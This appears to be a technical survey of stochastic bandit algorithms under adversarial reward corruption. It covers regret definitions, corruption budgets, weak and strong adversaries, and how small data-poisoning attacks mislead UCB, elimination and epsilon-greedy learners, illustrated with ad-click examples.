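# Bandit learning under adversarial corruption and best-of-both-worlds guarantees

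## Bandit problems, regret, and the random and adversarial models

In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one option from a fixed list and sees only the reward from that option. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the problem resembles that of a gambler choosing which of several machines to play next. Thompson wrote the first paper on the subject in 1933, motivated by clinical trials.

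Online advertising is a common example. A platform has one space on a web page and several advertisements that could fill it. It shows one to each visitor and earns money if the visitor clicks. The platform can learn the click rates only by showing the ads. Showing the current favourite brings reliable revenue, but trying another might reveal a better one. This would be a standard problem if every visitor were a person with stable tastes, but some are bots. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a form of click fraud in which a bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger a certain ad and never clicks on it. This lowers the ad's observed click rate, so the platform shows a competitor's ad instead.

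### Arms, gaps and regret

The learner is the algorithm that chooses among K options, called *arms*, over T *rounds*. In each round it plays one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For the ad platform, the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. *Bandit feedback* means that the learner sees only the reward of the arm it played. An investor, by contrast, can look up the price of shares she did not buy. Under bandit feedback, the learner's choices determine which data it gets, which causes much of the difficulty with poisoned data.

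Suppose for now that each arm has a fixed mean reward. The *gap* of an arm, written Δ, is the best arm's mean minus its own. *Regret* is how much less the learner earns over T rounds than it would have earned by playing the best single arm throughout. With fixed means, expected regret is the sum, over all inferior arms, of the arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner plays it. To bound expected regret, it is therefore enough to bound the expected number of times the learner plays each inferior arm.

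Strictly, that sum is the *pseudo-regret*, which compares the learner with the arm that has the highest expected reward. A harder standard is the arm with the highest total realized reward. An exercise in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows the difference. If all arms have mean 1/2, the pseudo-regret is zero whatever the learner does, but the expected regret against the arm that happened to do best is of order √(T log K). When one arm is clearly best in expectation, the two measures nearly coincide because that arm is almost certainly the best in hindsight too.

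To put numbers on the guarantees, suppose a website shows one of ten ads on each of a million page views, so K = 10 and T = 1,000,000. The best ad has a click rate of 0.5 and the other nine have click rates of 0.4, so each of the nine has a gap of 0.1. Real click rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple. Compared with always showing the best ad, always showing the same wrong ad loses an average of 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 clicks, and picking an ad at random each time loses 90,000.

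### Random rewards

In the random model, also called stochastic, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution, and every reward is an independent draw from it. After n plays of an arm, the true mean is within r = √(2 log T / n) of the observed average, except with probability at most 2/T⁴ (logarithms are natural). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded draws. The range within r of the observed average is the arm's *confidence interval*. In the example, r is about 0.53 after 100 plays, which is too large to tell a mean of 0.5 from one of 0.4, and about 0.05 after 10,000.

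*Active arm elimination*, which Slivkins calls successive elimination, uses these intervals to decide which arms to drop. The algorithm plays all remaining arms in turn, and after each pass it drops any arm whose interval lies entirely below another arm's. Eventually one arm remains, and the algorithm plays it until the end.

To bound the regret, Slivkins first shows that all the intervals contain their true means, for every arm and at every time, with probability at least 1 − 2/T². When they do, the algorithm never drops the best arm. As long as an inferior arm survives, its interval overlaps that of the best arm, and two overlapping intervals of half-width r can belong to means at most 4r apart. So an arm with gap Δ that has been played n times satisfies Δ ≤ 4√(2 log T / n), which gives n ≤ 32 log T / Δ². Each play adds Δ to the regret on average, so the arm contributes at most 32 log T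 / Δ. This bound is larger for smaller gaps because the number of plays needed to detect a gap grows with its inverse square, which outweighs the smaller regret per play. Summed over the inferior arms, the regret is of order Σ log T / Δ.

The *upper confidence bound* algorithm, or UCB, never drops an arm. In each round it plays the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, which can be high because the arm's average is good or because the algorithm has seldom played it. If UCB plays an inferior arm, that arm's upper end must be at least as high as the best arm's, which is at least the best mean. The inferior arm's upper end is also at most 2r above its own mean, so Δ ≤ 2r, and the arm gets at most about 8 log T / Δ² plays. Its regret is of the same order as elimination's.

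No sensible algorithm can improve on this order. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as log T, with a constant that depends on the arms, if the algorithm's plays of inferior arms grow more slowly than any power of T on every problem. The condition is needed because an algorithm that always plays arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is best. In the version for rewards of 0 or 1 in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), each inferior arm adds at least (Δ / kl) log T to the regret. Here kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the arm's distribution can be told from the best arm's. When the best mean is fixed well away from 0 and 1, the divergence is of order Δ², so the bound is again of order log T / Δ.

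In the example, Σ log T / Δ is 9 × 13.8 / 0.1, or about 1,240, but this omits constants. Slivkins's argument for UCB, taken literally, guarantees a regret of at most about 9,950. Sharper analyses reported by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi reduce the leading term to about half the plain rate, or 620. With click rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the Lai–Robbins bound is nearly the same. The 1,240 is therefore best used as a guide to how regret grows, not as a forecast of lost clicks.

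As Δ shrinks, the log T / Δ rate goes to infinity, but an arm with gap Δ can add at most ΔT to the regret. By combining these two bounds, Slivkins derives a second guarantee for both algorithms, of order √(KT log T), which holds for any gaps.

### Adversarial rewards

The adversarial model drops the distributions altogether. Rewards may be any numbers between 0 and 1, as if an opponent had chosen them to mislead the learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi picture a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoff of every machine in every round. The owner may write down the whole table in advance, or may adjust it in response to the gambler's past play. The learner still competes with the best single arm over the whole sequence. (If the owner reacts to the play, this comparison is harder to interpret, because a gambler who had stayed at one machine would have faced a different table.)

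In the adversarial model, any deterministic algorithm can suffer regret of at least T/2, because the opponent can simulate it and predict each choice. When the algorithm is about to play arm 1, the opponent gives a reward of 1 to arm 2 and 0 to every other arm. Otherwise, it gives 1 to arm 1 and 0 to the rest. The algorithm earns nothing in T rounds, while arms 1 and 2 together earn T, so one of them earns at least T/2. An algorithm can avoid this by drawing its arm at random from a probability distribution, since the opponent may know the distribution but not the outcome of the draw.

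Algorithms for this model usually work with losses, where a loss is one minus the reward. An ad with a click rate of 0.4 has a mean loss of 0.6. The arm with the highest total reward has the lowest total loss, and regret is the same whether computed from rewards or losses, so results carry over between the two versions.

A learner that sees only one loss per round still needs an estimate for every arm. With *importance weighting*, it divides the observed loss by the probability with which it chose that arm, and sets the estimates for all other arms to zero. If it shows an ad with probability 0.1 and the visitor does not click, the loss is 1 and the estimate is 10. Nine times in ten it shows another ad and the estimate is 0, so the average is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the true loss. The estimate is correct on average for every arm in every round, however the opponent chose the losses. But its variance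 is of order one over the probability, so the estimates for rarely played arms are very noisy.

*Exp3*, short for exponential weights for exploration and exploitation, builds on these estimates. It starts with equal probabilities. After each round it adds the new estimates to a running total for each arm and sets each arm's probability in proportion to exp(−η × total), where η is a learning rate. Arms with low estimated loss gain probability, but no arm's probability ever reaches zero. The proof in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi bounds the pseudo-regret by the sum of two terms, ηKT/2 for the noise of the estimates and (ln K)/η for the slow start from equal probabilities. Choosing η to balance the two terms gives a bound of √(2KT ln K), or about 6,790 in the example, for any sequence of rewards.

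Apart from its logarithmic factor, this bound has the best possible order. An adversary can generate rewards at random, so a hard random problem is also a hard adversarial one. Suppose every arm has mean reward 1/2 except one, whose mean is higher by √(K/T), or about 0.003 in the example. Some arm gets at most T/K plays, here 100,000, which is too few to detect so small an advantage. The regret is then of order T × √(K/T) = √(KT), and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove this lower bound with the constant 1/20. Audibert and Bubeck showed in 2009 that a different weighting rule removes the factor √(ln K) from the upper bound, so √(KT) is the right order.

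For ten ads and a million views, √(KT) is about 3,160, compared with 1,240 for the logarithmic rate. When the gaps are below about 0.04, the logarithmic formula gives the larger number. But the logarithmic rate grows much more slowly with the number of views. With a hundred times as many views, √(KT) rises tenfold to 31,600, while the logarithmic rate rises only to about 1,660.

### Where each kind of algorithm breaks down

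UCB and active arm elimination achieve low regret by giving up on inferior arms early. In the example, each inferior ad gets some thousands of showings and then few or none, so a small early share of the data determines which ads are shown for the rest of the million rounds. This is sound only if early visitors resemble later ones. If bots hold down the best ad's click rate in the opening phase, its interval falls below that of another ad and elimination drops it. The platform never shows that ad again, so it collects no data that could correct the mistake. According to Lykouris and colleagues, corrupting on the order of log T opening rounds is enough to cause this, and the loss in the example could then approach the full 100,000. UCB can in principle return to a neglected arm, but in its usual form that arm's interval widens only with the logarithm of the round number. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi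 note that UCB's regret also grows in proportion to T on certain fixed sequences.

Exp3 has the opposite weakness. Its guarantee holds under any such trick, but it gains little when the data are predictable, because its learning rate allows for the worst case throughout. In the example, η is about 0.0007. If we replace the noisy estimates with their means, each inferior ad falls behind the best by exactly 0.1 per round, and its probability relative to the best ad takes about 14,700 rounds to shrink by a factor of e (2.7). The total regret from playing inferior ads is then roughly (ln K)/η, or about 3,390. This total does not depend on the gap, so doubling the gap would leave it unchanged, while making the problem much easier for UCB. Exp3 tuned this way has regret of order √T even when every click is genuine, although related algorithms such as Tsallis-INF avoid this trade-off by weighting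 the arms differently.

### Between the two models

Most platforms fit neither model. Most clicks follow stable patterns, so the adversarial model is too pessimistic, but a minority do not, so the random model doesn't fit either. Models of adversarial corruption lie in between. In the version of Lykouris and colleagues, each arm's reward is first drawn at random, as in the random model. An adversary then sees these rewards and may change some of them before the learner receives anything, up to a limit on the total change called the *corruption budget*. With a budget of zero this is the random model, and as the budget approaches T the adversary can dictate every reward. The aim is an algorithm whose regret stays near the logarithmic rate when there is little corruption and rises gradually as corruption increases.

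The adversary can represent accidental corruption as well as deliberate attacks. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends restaurants. A competitor's fake reviews can corrupt its data, and so can nearby construction that makes a good restaurant unpleasant for a few months. A guarantee against the worst possible alteration of a given size covers both.

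## Stating what the adversary can change and how regret is counted

A guarantee for corrupted bandits depends on what the adversary may alter, how the total alteration is measured, and which rewards are used to compute regret. Papers make these choices differently but often use the same symbols, so two bounds with the same formula can mean different things.

### The protocol and the corruption budget

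In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, each round has four steps:

1. The learner picks a probability distribution over the K arms.
2. Each arm produces a true reward, an independent draw from its own fixed distribution.
3. The adversary sees these true rewards, the learner's distribution and everything that happened in earlier rounds. It may replace any of the rewards with another value between 0 and 1.
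4. The learner draws an arm from its distribution and receives the altered reward of that arm.

The learner never finds out whether the reward it received was the true one. Write s_t(a) for the true reward of arm a in round t, and r_t(a) for the reward after step 3. The corruption in round t is the largest change to any arm, and the corruption budget adds this up over rounds:

C = Σ_t max_a |r_t(a) − s_t(a)|

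C counts only the largest change in each round, and no change can exceed 1, so C is at most T. Altering ten ads in a round can therefore add no more to C than altering one. Suppose the adversary hides every click on the best ad, whose click rate is 0.5, for 1,000 rounds. About half of those visitors would not have clicked anyway, so this adds about 500 to C. In each round where the adversary hides a click, it can also add a click to each of the other nine ads without increasing C further.

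Lykouris and colleagues require the total corruption to stay below C on every possible run. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, treat C as random, because the adversary reacts to the learner's actions and the total corruption therefore varies from run to run. Their bounds use the actual total.

Taking the maximum over arms can make the regret bound looser than necessary, and Lykouris and colleagues also give their main result with a separate budget for each arm, C(a) = Σ_t |r_t(a) − s_t(a)|. In each inferior arm's part of the bound, the larger of that arm's budget and the best arm's budget replaces C. If an adversary changes one inferior ad's rewards by a total of 5,000 and leaves the best ad's rewards alone, only that inferior ad's part of the bound gets worse. The best arm's budget appears in every part because an attack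 on the best arm alone can make every other arm look good by comparison.

Other papers count altered rounds and ignore the size of the changes. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) studies learners that see some information about each visitor before choosing. Its adversary chooses at most C rounds in advance, and in those rounds it may replace all the rewards and the visitor information. If an adversary lowers a rating by 0.1 in each of 10,000 rounds, the count is 10,000 and the sum of the changes is 1,000. The sum never exceeds the count, so a bound stated with the sum is at least as good as the same formula stated with the count. For clicks the two are equal, since every change has size 1.

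### Weak and strong adversaries

Swapping steps 3 and 4 changes the problem considerably. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives the usual definitions. A *weak* adversary, as in the protocol above, must commit to a change for every arm before the learner draws one. A *strong* adversary decides what to change after seeing the drawn arm and its reward. Its budget, C = Σ_t |change to the played arm's reward|, counts only changes to rewards that the learner would have received.

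*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the adversary lowers the reward below the mean of the next-best arm whenever the learner plays the best arm. Suppose this lowers the best ad's click rate from 0.5 to 0.3, and the misled learner still shows that ad at random in one out of every hundred of a million rounds. A strong adversary, which knows when the ad is shown, changes the reward only in those rounds, for a total corruption of 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 on average. A weak adversary does not know which rounds they will be, so it has to lower the ad's reward in all million, for a total corruption of 200,000.

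The difference between a weak and a strong adversary matters only if the learner randomizes its choice of arm. UCB and active arm elimination are deterministic, so a weak adversary can predict the next arm and corrupt the same rounds a strong one would.

Random choice gives no such protection against a strong adversary, and importance weighting can increase the damage. If the learner shows an ad with probability 0.01, hiding a click raises the ad's estimated loss by 1/0.01 = 100. A weak adversary achieves this only one time in a hundred, so each unit of its budget moves the estimate by 1 on average. A strong adversary can wait for the rounds in which the learner draws the rare ad and raise the estimate by 100 each time. Di and Gu explain that strong corruption breaks the reward estimates of standard adversarial algorithms in this way.

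Some papers fall between the definitions. In *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025), the learner shows an ordered list of items, and the adversary picks its changes after seeing the list but before the visitor's random clicks. The budget counts the largest change among the items in the list. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), mean rewards depend linearly on known features of the arms, and the adversary is stronger than most because it knows the true means, the chosen arm and the random noise in the reward.

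Labels for adversaries vary between papers. Wang and colleagues call the adversary of Lykouris and colleagues "medium" and reserve "weak" for one that ignores the learner's choices. They also use "attack" for strong adversaries and "corruption" for weaker ones, but many other authors do not make this distinction. The order of the steps in the protocol is therefore a safer guide than the labels.

### A fixed rate of corruption

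A fixed total amount of corruption suits an attacker with limited resources, but with measurement errors or a constant share of fake accounts, the number of bad observations grows with the number of rounds. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) studies this case using a model that Huber introduced into statistics in 1964. The learner observes a genuine draw from the chosen arm with probability 1 − ε and a draw from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε, where ε is known and below 1/2. The arbitrary distribution can differ between arms and rounds, and its values are unbounded, so one false observation may be a million when genuine ones are near 1. Regret counts only the genuine rewards.

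The budget C is of little use here because the total change may be unbounded. Even if all observations lie between 0 and 1, about εT of them are false, which is 10,000 in a million rounds when ε = 0.01. Regret can still be logarithmic if the gaps are too large for the contamination to hide. The adversary can make an ad with true click rate p show any rate from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε. With ε = 0.01, the best ad in the example shows at least 0.495 and an inferior one at most 0.406, so enough data will distinguish them. At ε = 1/11, or about 9%, the adversary can make both show 0.4545, and at this or any higher ε no amount of data can distinguish them. Agrawal and colleagues find a similar minimum gap for normally distributed rewards of known variance.

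They also prove that constructing a confidence interval for an arm's true mean requires knowing an upper limit on ε. If ε could be as high as 1/2, an observed click rate of 0.4 is compatible with any true rate from 0 to 0.8. A learner facing a fixed total C is better off because the false share of its data shrinks over time.

Two milder versions keep the rewards bounded. Gupta and colleagues let the adversary contaminate each round independently with an unknown probability η. For active arm elimination, the effect is like shifting every mean by at most η, and the regret is of order ηT plus the usual logarithmic term. The ηT term comes from arms whose gaps are small enough for such a shift to erase. Seldin and Slivkins, in 2014, let the number of altered observations of an arm grow with time, up to a quarter of the gap times the number of rounds so far, so the adversary can at most halve a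 gap. With a gap of 0.1, it may alter 25 observations of an arm in the first 1,000 rounds. Gupta and colleagues object that this rules out almost any corruption early on, when random-model algorithms are easiest to mislead.

### Fixed gaps with moving means

Rewards can change a great deal without changing which arm is better. *Beating Stochastic and Adversarial Semi-bandits Optimally and Simultaneously* (2019) gives the example of a computer network under periodic attack, in which the delay on every link rises by about the same amount. Wei and Luo proposed a model for such cases in 2018, the *stochastically constrained adversary*. In this model, the difference between any two arms' mean rewards stays the same in every round, but the means may change, even in response to the learner's past choices.

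Suppose every ad's click rate falls by 0.2 at weekends, from 0.5 to 0.3 for the best ad and from 0.4 to 0.2 for the others. If an analyst treats the weekday rates as the truth and the fall as corruption, 250,000 weekend page views use up a corruption budget of 50,000. In Wei and Luo's model the fall uses none of the budget, because the best ad's click rate is still 0.1 higher than the others'. The problem is still harder than one with fixed click rates, because a learner that compares plain averages can misrank the ads if it has shown one mostly at weekends and another mostly on weekdays.

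### The self-bounding condition

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, bring several of these models under one inequality. A problem satisfies the *self-bounding condition* if there are gaps Δ_i and a constant C such that

regret ≥ Σ_t Σ_i Δ_i × P(the learner plays arm i in round t) − C

Regret here is pseudo-regret in the rewards that the learner receives, and the double sum adds up the expected number of plays of each inferior arm, weighted by its gap. The inequality needs to hold only at the final round T. Regret then falls below this sum by at most C, so a learner that plays inferior arms often enough must incur regret. Proofs of logarithmic regret combine this lower bound with an upper bound on the same regret.

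In the random model the condition holds with C = 0, because pseudo-regret equals the double sum. The two are also equal when the means change but the gaps stay fixed.

In the corrupted model, the learner's regret in corrupted rewards against the arm that did best after corruption is at least its regret against the arm that was best before corruption. Replacing the corrupted rewards of the arms the learner played with their true rewards changes the latter regret by at most the corruption budget C, and doing the same for the arm that was best before corruption changes it by at most C again. The result is the regret in true rewards, which is the double sum, so the condition holds with a constant of 2C. The argument also works when the means of the uncorrupted rewards move but their gaps stay fixed, and when corruption changes which arm looks best.

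For other models the condition holds but restricts little. Any bandit problem with rewards between 0 and 1, even a fully adversarial one, satisfies it with a constant of order T. With bounded rewards and a fixed contamination rate ε, the constant can be as large as 2εT, which also grows with T. Zimmert and Seldin could not prove logarithmic regret for their algorithm in the model of Seldin and Slivkins, and report that an earlier proof of theirs was wrong. The framework does not cover CRIMED's unbounded observations. The subtraction above still works for strong adversaries, but the accompanying upper bounds assume that the adversary fixes the rewards before the learner draws an arm.

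### Which rewards count

Lykouris and colleagues count the altered reward as the reward the learner receives. Their main definition is *observed-reward regret*, the maximum over arms a of Σ_t [r_t(a) − r_t(a_t)], where a_t is the arm played in round t. *True-reward regret* replaces r with s. Gupta and colleagues use a version with means, which sums the gap of the arm played in each round. They also define regret *on unaltered rounds*, which excludes every round the adversary altered.

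Observed-reward and true-reward regret differ by at most 2C. Regret against a fixed arm is that arm's total reward minus the learner's, and the adversary can change each total by at most C. This bound holds for every arm, so it also holds for the best one. The difference can reach 2C in a single round. Suppose the best arm's true reward is 1 and the played arm's is 0, so the regret against the best arm in that round is 1. Swapping the two rewards uses one unit of corruption and changes that regret to −1. Similarly, dropping the altered rounds changes observed-reward regret by at most the number of those rounds.

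A bound that contains a term of order C holds for both observed-reward and true-reward regret, up to constants. A bound with a smaller dependence on C does not carry over unchanged. For example, Zimmert and Seldin's guarantee for Tsallis-INF bounds observed-reward regret and grows only with the square root of C once C is large. Converting it to true-reward regret adds a term of order C.

### Why true-reward regret must grow with C

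Gupta and colleagues show with a two-arm example that no algorithm can avoid that term. One arm always gives reward 1 and the other always gives 0. In each round the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2. Each arm then gives 1 half the time, at random, so the learner's observations have the same distribution whichever arm is truly better. Each swap adds one unit of corruption, so the expected total over T rounds is T/2. In at least one of the two possible cases, any algorithm plays the worse arm in at least half the rounds on average. Its expected regret on the true rewards is then at least T/2, which equals the expected corruption.

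For a smaller budget, the adversary swaps in this way during only the first 2C rounds and then leaves the rewards alone. The learner loses about C before it receives any useful data, even if it knows C. To be sure of staying within budget, the adversary can instead show a reward of 1/2 for both arms in those 2C rounds, which uses exactly 1/2 unit of budget per round.

A small gap does not protect the learner either. Suppose two ads have click rates of 0.5 and 0.4. In 30% of rounds the visitor would click the better ad but not the other, and the adversary swaps the two rewards in one sixth of these rounds. Both ads then have an observed click rate of 0.45. The adversary uses 0.05 of corruption per round on average, and a learner that cannot tell the ads apart and shows each half the time loses 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 per round. Each wrong choice loses less reward than it would with a larger gap,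 but the adversary needs less corruption per round to hide the gap, so it can hide it for more rounds.

The corruption term remains even when the learner sees every arm's reward. In the 0-and-1 example, a learner that saw both rewards would see one arm return 1 and the other 0, and each arm would return 1 equally often. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) studies the setting in which the learner sees the losses of all N options, and finds that the best possible regret is of order log(N)/Δ + C.

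This does not contradict Exp3's guarantee of regret of order √T for any sequence of rewards, because that guarantee concerns observed rewards. In the swapping example, the observed rewards of both arms are fair coin tosses, so a learner that picks at random has almost no regret on observed rewards, but its regret on true rewards is T/2.

The same thing happens if regret covers only the unaltered rounds. The adversary leaves about T/2 rounds alone, and in these the better arm earns 1 and a random choice earns 1/2 on average, for a regret of T/4. In the T/2 swapped rounds, the better arm appears to earn 0 while a random choice still earns 1/2, for a regret of −T/4, which brings the total to zero. Gupta and colleagues explain that Exp3 can meet its guarantee by offsetting real losses on unaltered rounds with apparent gains on swapped ones.

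Converting regret from observed to true rewards adds at most 2C to the bound, where C is the corruption budget. For ten ads and a million views, Exp3's regret bound in observed rewards is about 6,790, so with a budget of 10,000 its true-reward regret is at most about 26,800. With a budget of 50,000, the converted bound exceeds 100,000, the most any learner can lose in this example, so it guarantees nothing.

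### Averages and high-probability bounds

Regret varies from run to run, and authors summarise this variation differently. Pseudo-regret compares only expected totals, so good runs can offset bad ones. For example, an algorithm with a regret of 10,000 on half its runs and −10,000 on the other half, against the same arm, has zero pseudo-regret. Regret measured on observed rewards can be negative because a learner can beat every fixed arm when rewards change over time. The sum of the gaps of the arms played is never negative, so good runs cannot offset bad ones under that measure.

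A *high-probability* bound excludes such cases by guaranteeing that regret stays below some value R(T, δ) on all but a fraction δ of runs. Gupta and colleagues prove such a bound for the sum of gaps on a single run. They also call this sum pseudo-regret, although they take no expectation, so a reader should check which meaning a theorem uses.

A high-probability bound on true-reward regret implies a bound on its average. If δ = 1/T, the runs where the bound fails have regret at most T each, so they add at most 1 to the average. A bound on the average alone gives much weaker information about single runs. Gupta and colleagues also convert a bound B on the sum of gaps into a bound on realised regret, which compares the rewards that the arms actually drew. When every gap exceeds √(ln(K/δ)/T), realised regret is at most B + √(B ln(1/δ) / Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap, except on at most a fraction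 3δ of runs. In the example with δ = 0.01, the gaps are 0.1, above the required 0.0026, so a bound of 10,000 on the sum of gaps becomes about 10,700 on realised regret.

### Choosing a notion for an application

In click fraud, a bot visit usually has no customer behind it, so no ad could have earned anything real. Gupta and colleagues argue that regret should therefore exclude such rounds. The natural measure of corruption is the number of bot visits. A weak adversary is enough to describe these visits, even though the bot sees the ad before deciding whether to click, because its response to each possible ad can be treated as fixed in advance and the visit uses up a round whichever ad appears. An attacker who sees the ad and then chooses which genuine visitors' records to edit is a strong adversary. Because those visitors are real, true-reward regret is the right standard in that case.

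For spam, Lykouris and colleagues say the alterations should not count as reward, so regret is again measured on the true rewards. Anyone using such a guarantee should expect a term of order C and check whether it is small compared with the loss from always choosing a wrong arm.

Observed-reward regret is the right measure when the world really changes. In the restaurant example, diners who come during the construction next door have a worse evening, and their lower ratings are accurate. Exp3's √T bound then applies to what the diners experience. If the change affects all the restaurants about equally, as a spell of bad weather might, the model with fixed gaps and moving means describes it without using any corruption budget. Regret still compares the learner with a single restaurant for the whole period. A recommender can therefore have low regret even if it sent people to the restaurant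 beside the construction throughout the works, as long as that restaurant was the best choice over the year.

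## How a small amount of corruption defeats standard algorithms

An adversary with a corruption budget of C can make any algorithm lose an amount of order C, measured on the true rewards. Standard algorithms for random rewards can lose far more, because they settle on an arm early. A budget that grows with log T is enough to corrupt the opening phase and make the learner's loss grow with T.

### An elimination example

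As an example, suppose active arm elimination runs for T = 1,000,000 rounds on two arms with mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. The algorithm plays the arms in turn. After n plays of each, their confidence intervals have half-width √(log(2KT/δ)/n), where K = 2 is the number of arms and δ = 0.01 is the failure probability that the designer accepts. The logarithm is then log(400,000,000), or about 19.8.

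Without corruption, the observed averages settle near 0.9 and 0.5. The algorithm drops the worse arm once the averages differ by more than two half-widths. This requires 0.4 > 2√(19.8/n), which first holds at n = 496. Each play of the worse arm loses 0.4 on average, so the total regret is about 198.

Now suppose the adversary replaces every reward of the better arm with 0. That arm's average is then 0, while the worse arm's stays near 0.5, so the algorithm drops the better arm once 0.5 > 2√(19.8/n), at n = 317. Chance variation in the worse arm's average typically moves this point by a few dozen plays. The replaced rewards averaged 0.9, so the total corruption is 317 × 0.9, or about 285. The adversary can then stop. The algorithm plays the worse arm in the remaining 999,366 rounds and loses 0.4 in each, which adds about 400,000 to the regret. This is about 1,400 times the corruption and 2,000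 times the regret without corruption.

The adversary needs even less corruption if it also raises the worse arm's rewards to 1. The averages then differ by 1, and the algorithm eliminates the better arm after 80 plays of each arm, at a total change of about 112. The adversary gains more from the attack in a longer run. With a hundred million rounds, setting the better arm's rewards to 0 takes a total change of about 352 instead of 285, and the loss rises to about 40 million.

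### Why a good learner is cheap to mislead

UCB never drops an arm, but a small amount of corruption can still defeat it. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018) studies a version in which the upper end of an arm's interval is its observed average plus 3σ√(log t / n), where t is the current round, n is the number of times the arm has been played, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 is always large enough, which makes the added term 1.5√(log t / n). If the adversary changes every reward of the better arm to 0, UCB returns to that arm only while this term exceeds about 0.5, which happens about 9 log t times. Over a million rounds, this comes to 124 plays and a total change of about 112, and the regret is again close to 400,000.

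In the altered data the worse arm is the best one, so the learner finds it and rarely plays anything else, as designed. The less often a learner plays arms that look inferior, the fewer rewards the adversary has to alter. Jun and colleagues make this precise with an attacker that knows the true means and wants to promote one *target arm*. Whenever the learner plays an arm better than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by slightly more than that arm's advantage. Any algorithm with regret of order log T then plays the target arm in all but about log T rounds, and the attacker's changes to the rewards also total order log T. Raising the target arm's rewards would be a poor strategy, because the attacker would have to change the reward in almost every round.

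An attacker that doesn't know the means could subtract a fixed amount from the rewards of every arm except the target, but a wrong guess can waste a lot of corruption. In the example, subtracting 0.3 lowers the better arm's mean to 0.6, still above the target's 0.5. The learner keeps playing the better arm, so the attacker uses 0.3 of corruption per round, up to 300,000 in total, without getting the learner to switch to the target.

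The main result of Jun and colleagues is that the attacker does not need the means. Their attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the reward before it reaches the learner, and it knows the noise level σ. It estimates the rest from the rewards as they arrive, and lowers the other arms' rewards just enough to keep their averages below the target's by a safety margin. The paper proves guarantees against two algorithms:

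- *ε-greedy* plays the arm with the highest average so far, except that with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. With ε shrinking in proportion to 1/t, the attacker makes the learner choose the target arm in every round without random exploration. The cost is of order log T times the sum of the other arms' advantages over the target, plus a smaller term for noise.
- Against UCB, the learner plays the target arm in at least T − (K − 1)(2 + 9 log T) rounds if the attacker sets its safety margin in proportion to σ. The cost is again of order log T.

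Their simulations used two arms with normally distributed rewards, and the target was the worse arm. Against ε-greedy, with a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the learner played the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. The 6 exceptions in each case are about what random exploration alone would produce. Against UCB over ten million rounds, the learner played the target in all but 2 rounds under attack and in only 156 without it. Most of the total corruption came near the beginning, and the total grew slowly after that.

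Later attacks need even less knowledge. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, describe an attack that causes regret proportional to T with total corruption logarithmic in T, without knowing which bandit algorithm the learner runs. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) analyses an attacker that ignores the true rewards and overwrites observations with zero. Against an algorithm with logarithmic regret, the attacker needs about log T overwrites on average. This attack suits click data, where reporting a zero only requires deleting a click.

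### Fewer but larger changes

Jun and colleagues also found an attack on UCB that needs less corruption, of order Kσ√(log T) in total, if the attacker knows T in advance. They left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T could match this. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) showed that one can, up to factors of order log log T. The attacker pushes an arm's average reward down by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of times the learner has played it, so the learner plays each non-target arm only about log log T times. Zuo also showed that the same order of corruption is enough against Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm and plays the arm with the highest draw.

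The attacker needs less total corruption when it can make a few extreme changes. In the two-arm example, suppose the attacker may report any number as a reward. After a single play of the better arm, UCB adds 1.5√(log T), or about 5.6, to its average. If the attacker reports −5.1 for that one play, the arm's upper confidence bound stays below 0.5 for the whole million rounds. The total corruption is about 6, compared with 112 when the attacker could report nothing lower than 0.

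An attacker cannot do this with clicks or star ratings, because the lowest reward it can report is 0. UCB keeps playing each other arm until that arm's bonus falls below the target arm's mean μ, which takes about 9σ² log T / μ² plays. The total corruption is then of order log T, so Zuo's improvement does not carry over to bounded rewards. Jun and colleagues say that bounded rewards need a new analysis. The number of plays also grows as μ shrinks. With σ = 1/2 and a target click rate of 0.01, the formula gives about 311,000 plays of each other arm in a million rounds, so an attacker that can only delete clicks would need a very large amount of corruption to promote such an ad.

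Zuo also proved lower bounds for two arms with normally distributed rewards. If the attacker changes the rewards UCB receives by a total of less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, then with probability 0.9 the learner still plays the better arm in more than T/26 rounds, once T is large enough. So √(log T) is the right order of growth, but the constant in the lower bound is small. With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the threshold is below zero even at a million rounds, so the bound doesn't rule out any attack.

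Attacking ε-greedy takes total corruption of at least order Δ log T, which the attack of Jun and colleagues already achieves. The requirement differs from UCB's because one extreme observation keeps UCB away from an arm for a very long time, whereas ε-greedy keeps trying every arm at random regardless of past observations, so the attacker must offset the gap each time.

### Altering the choice instead of the reward

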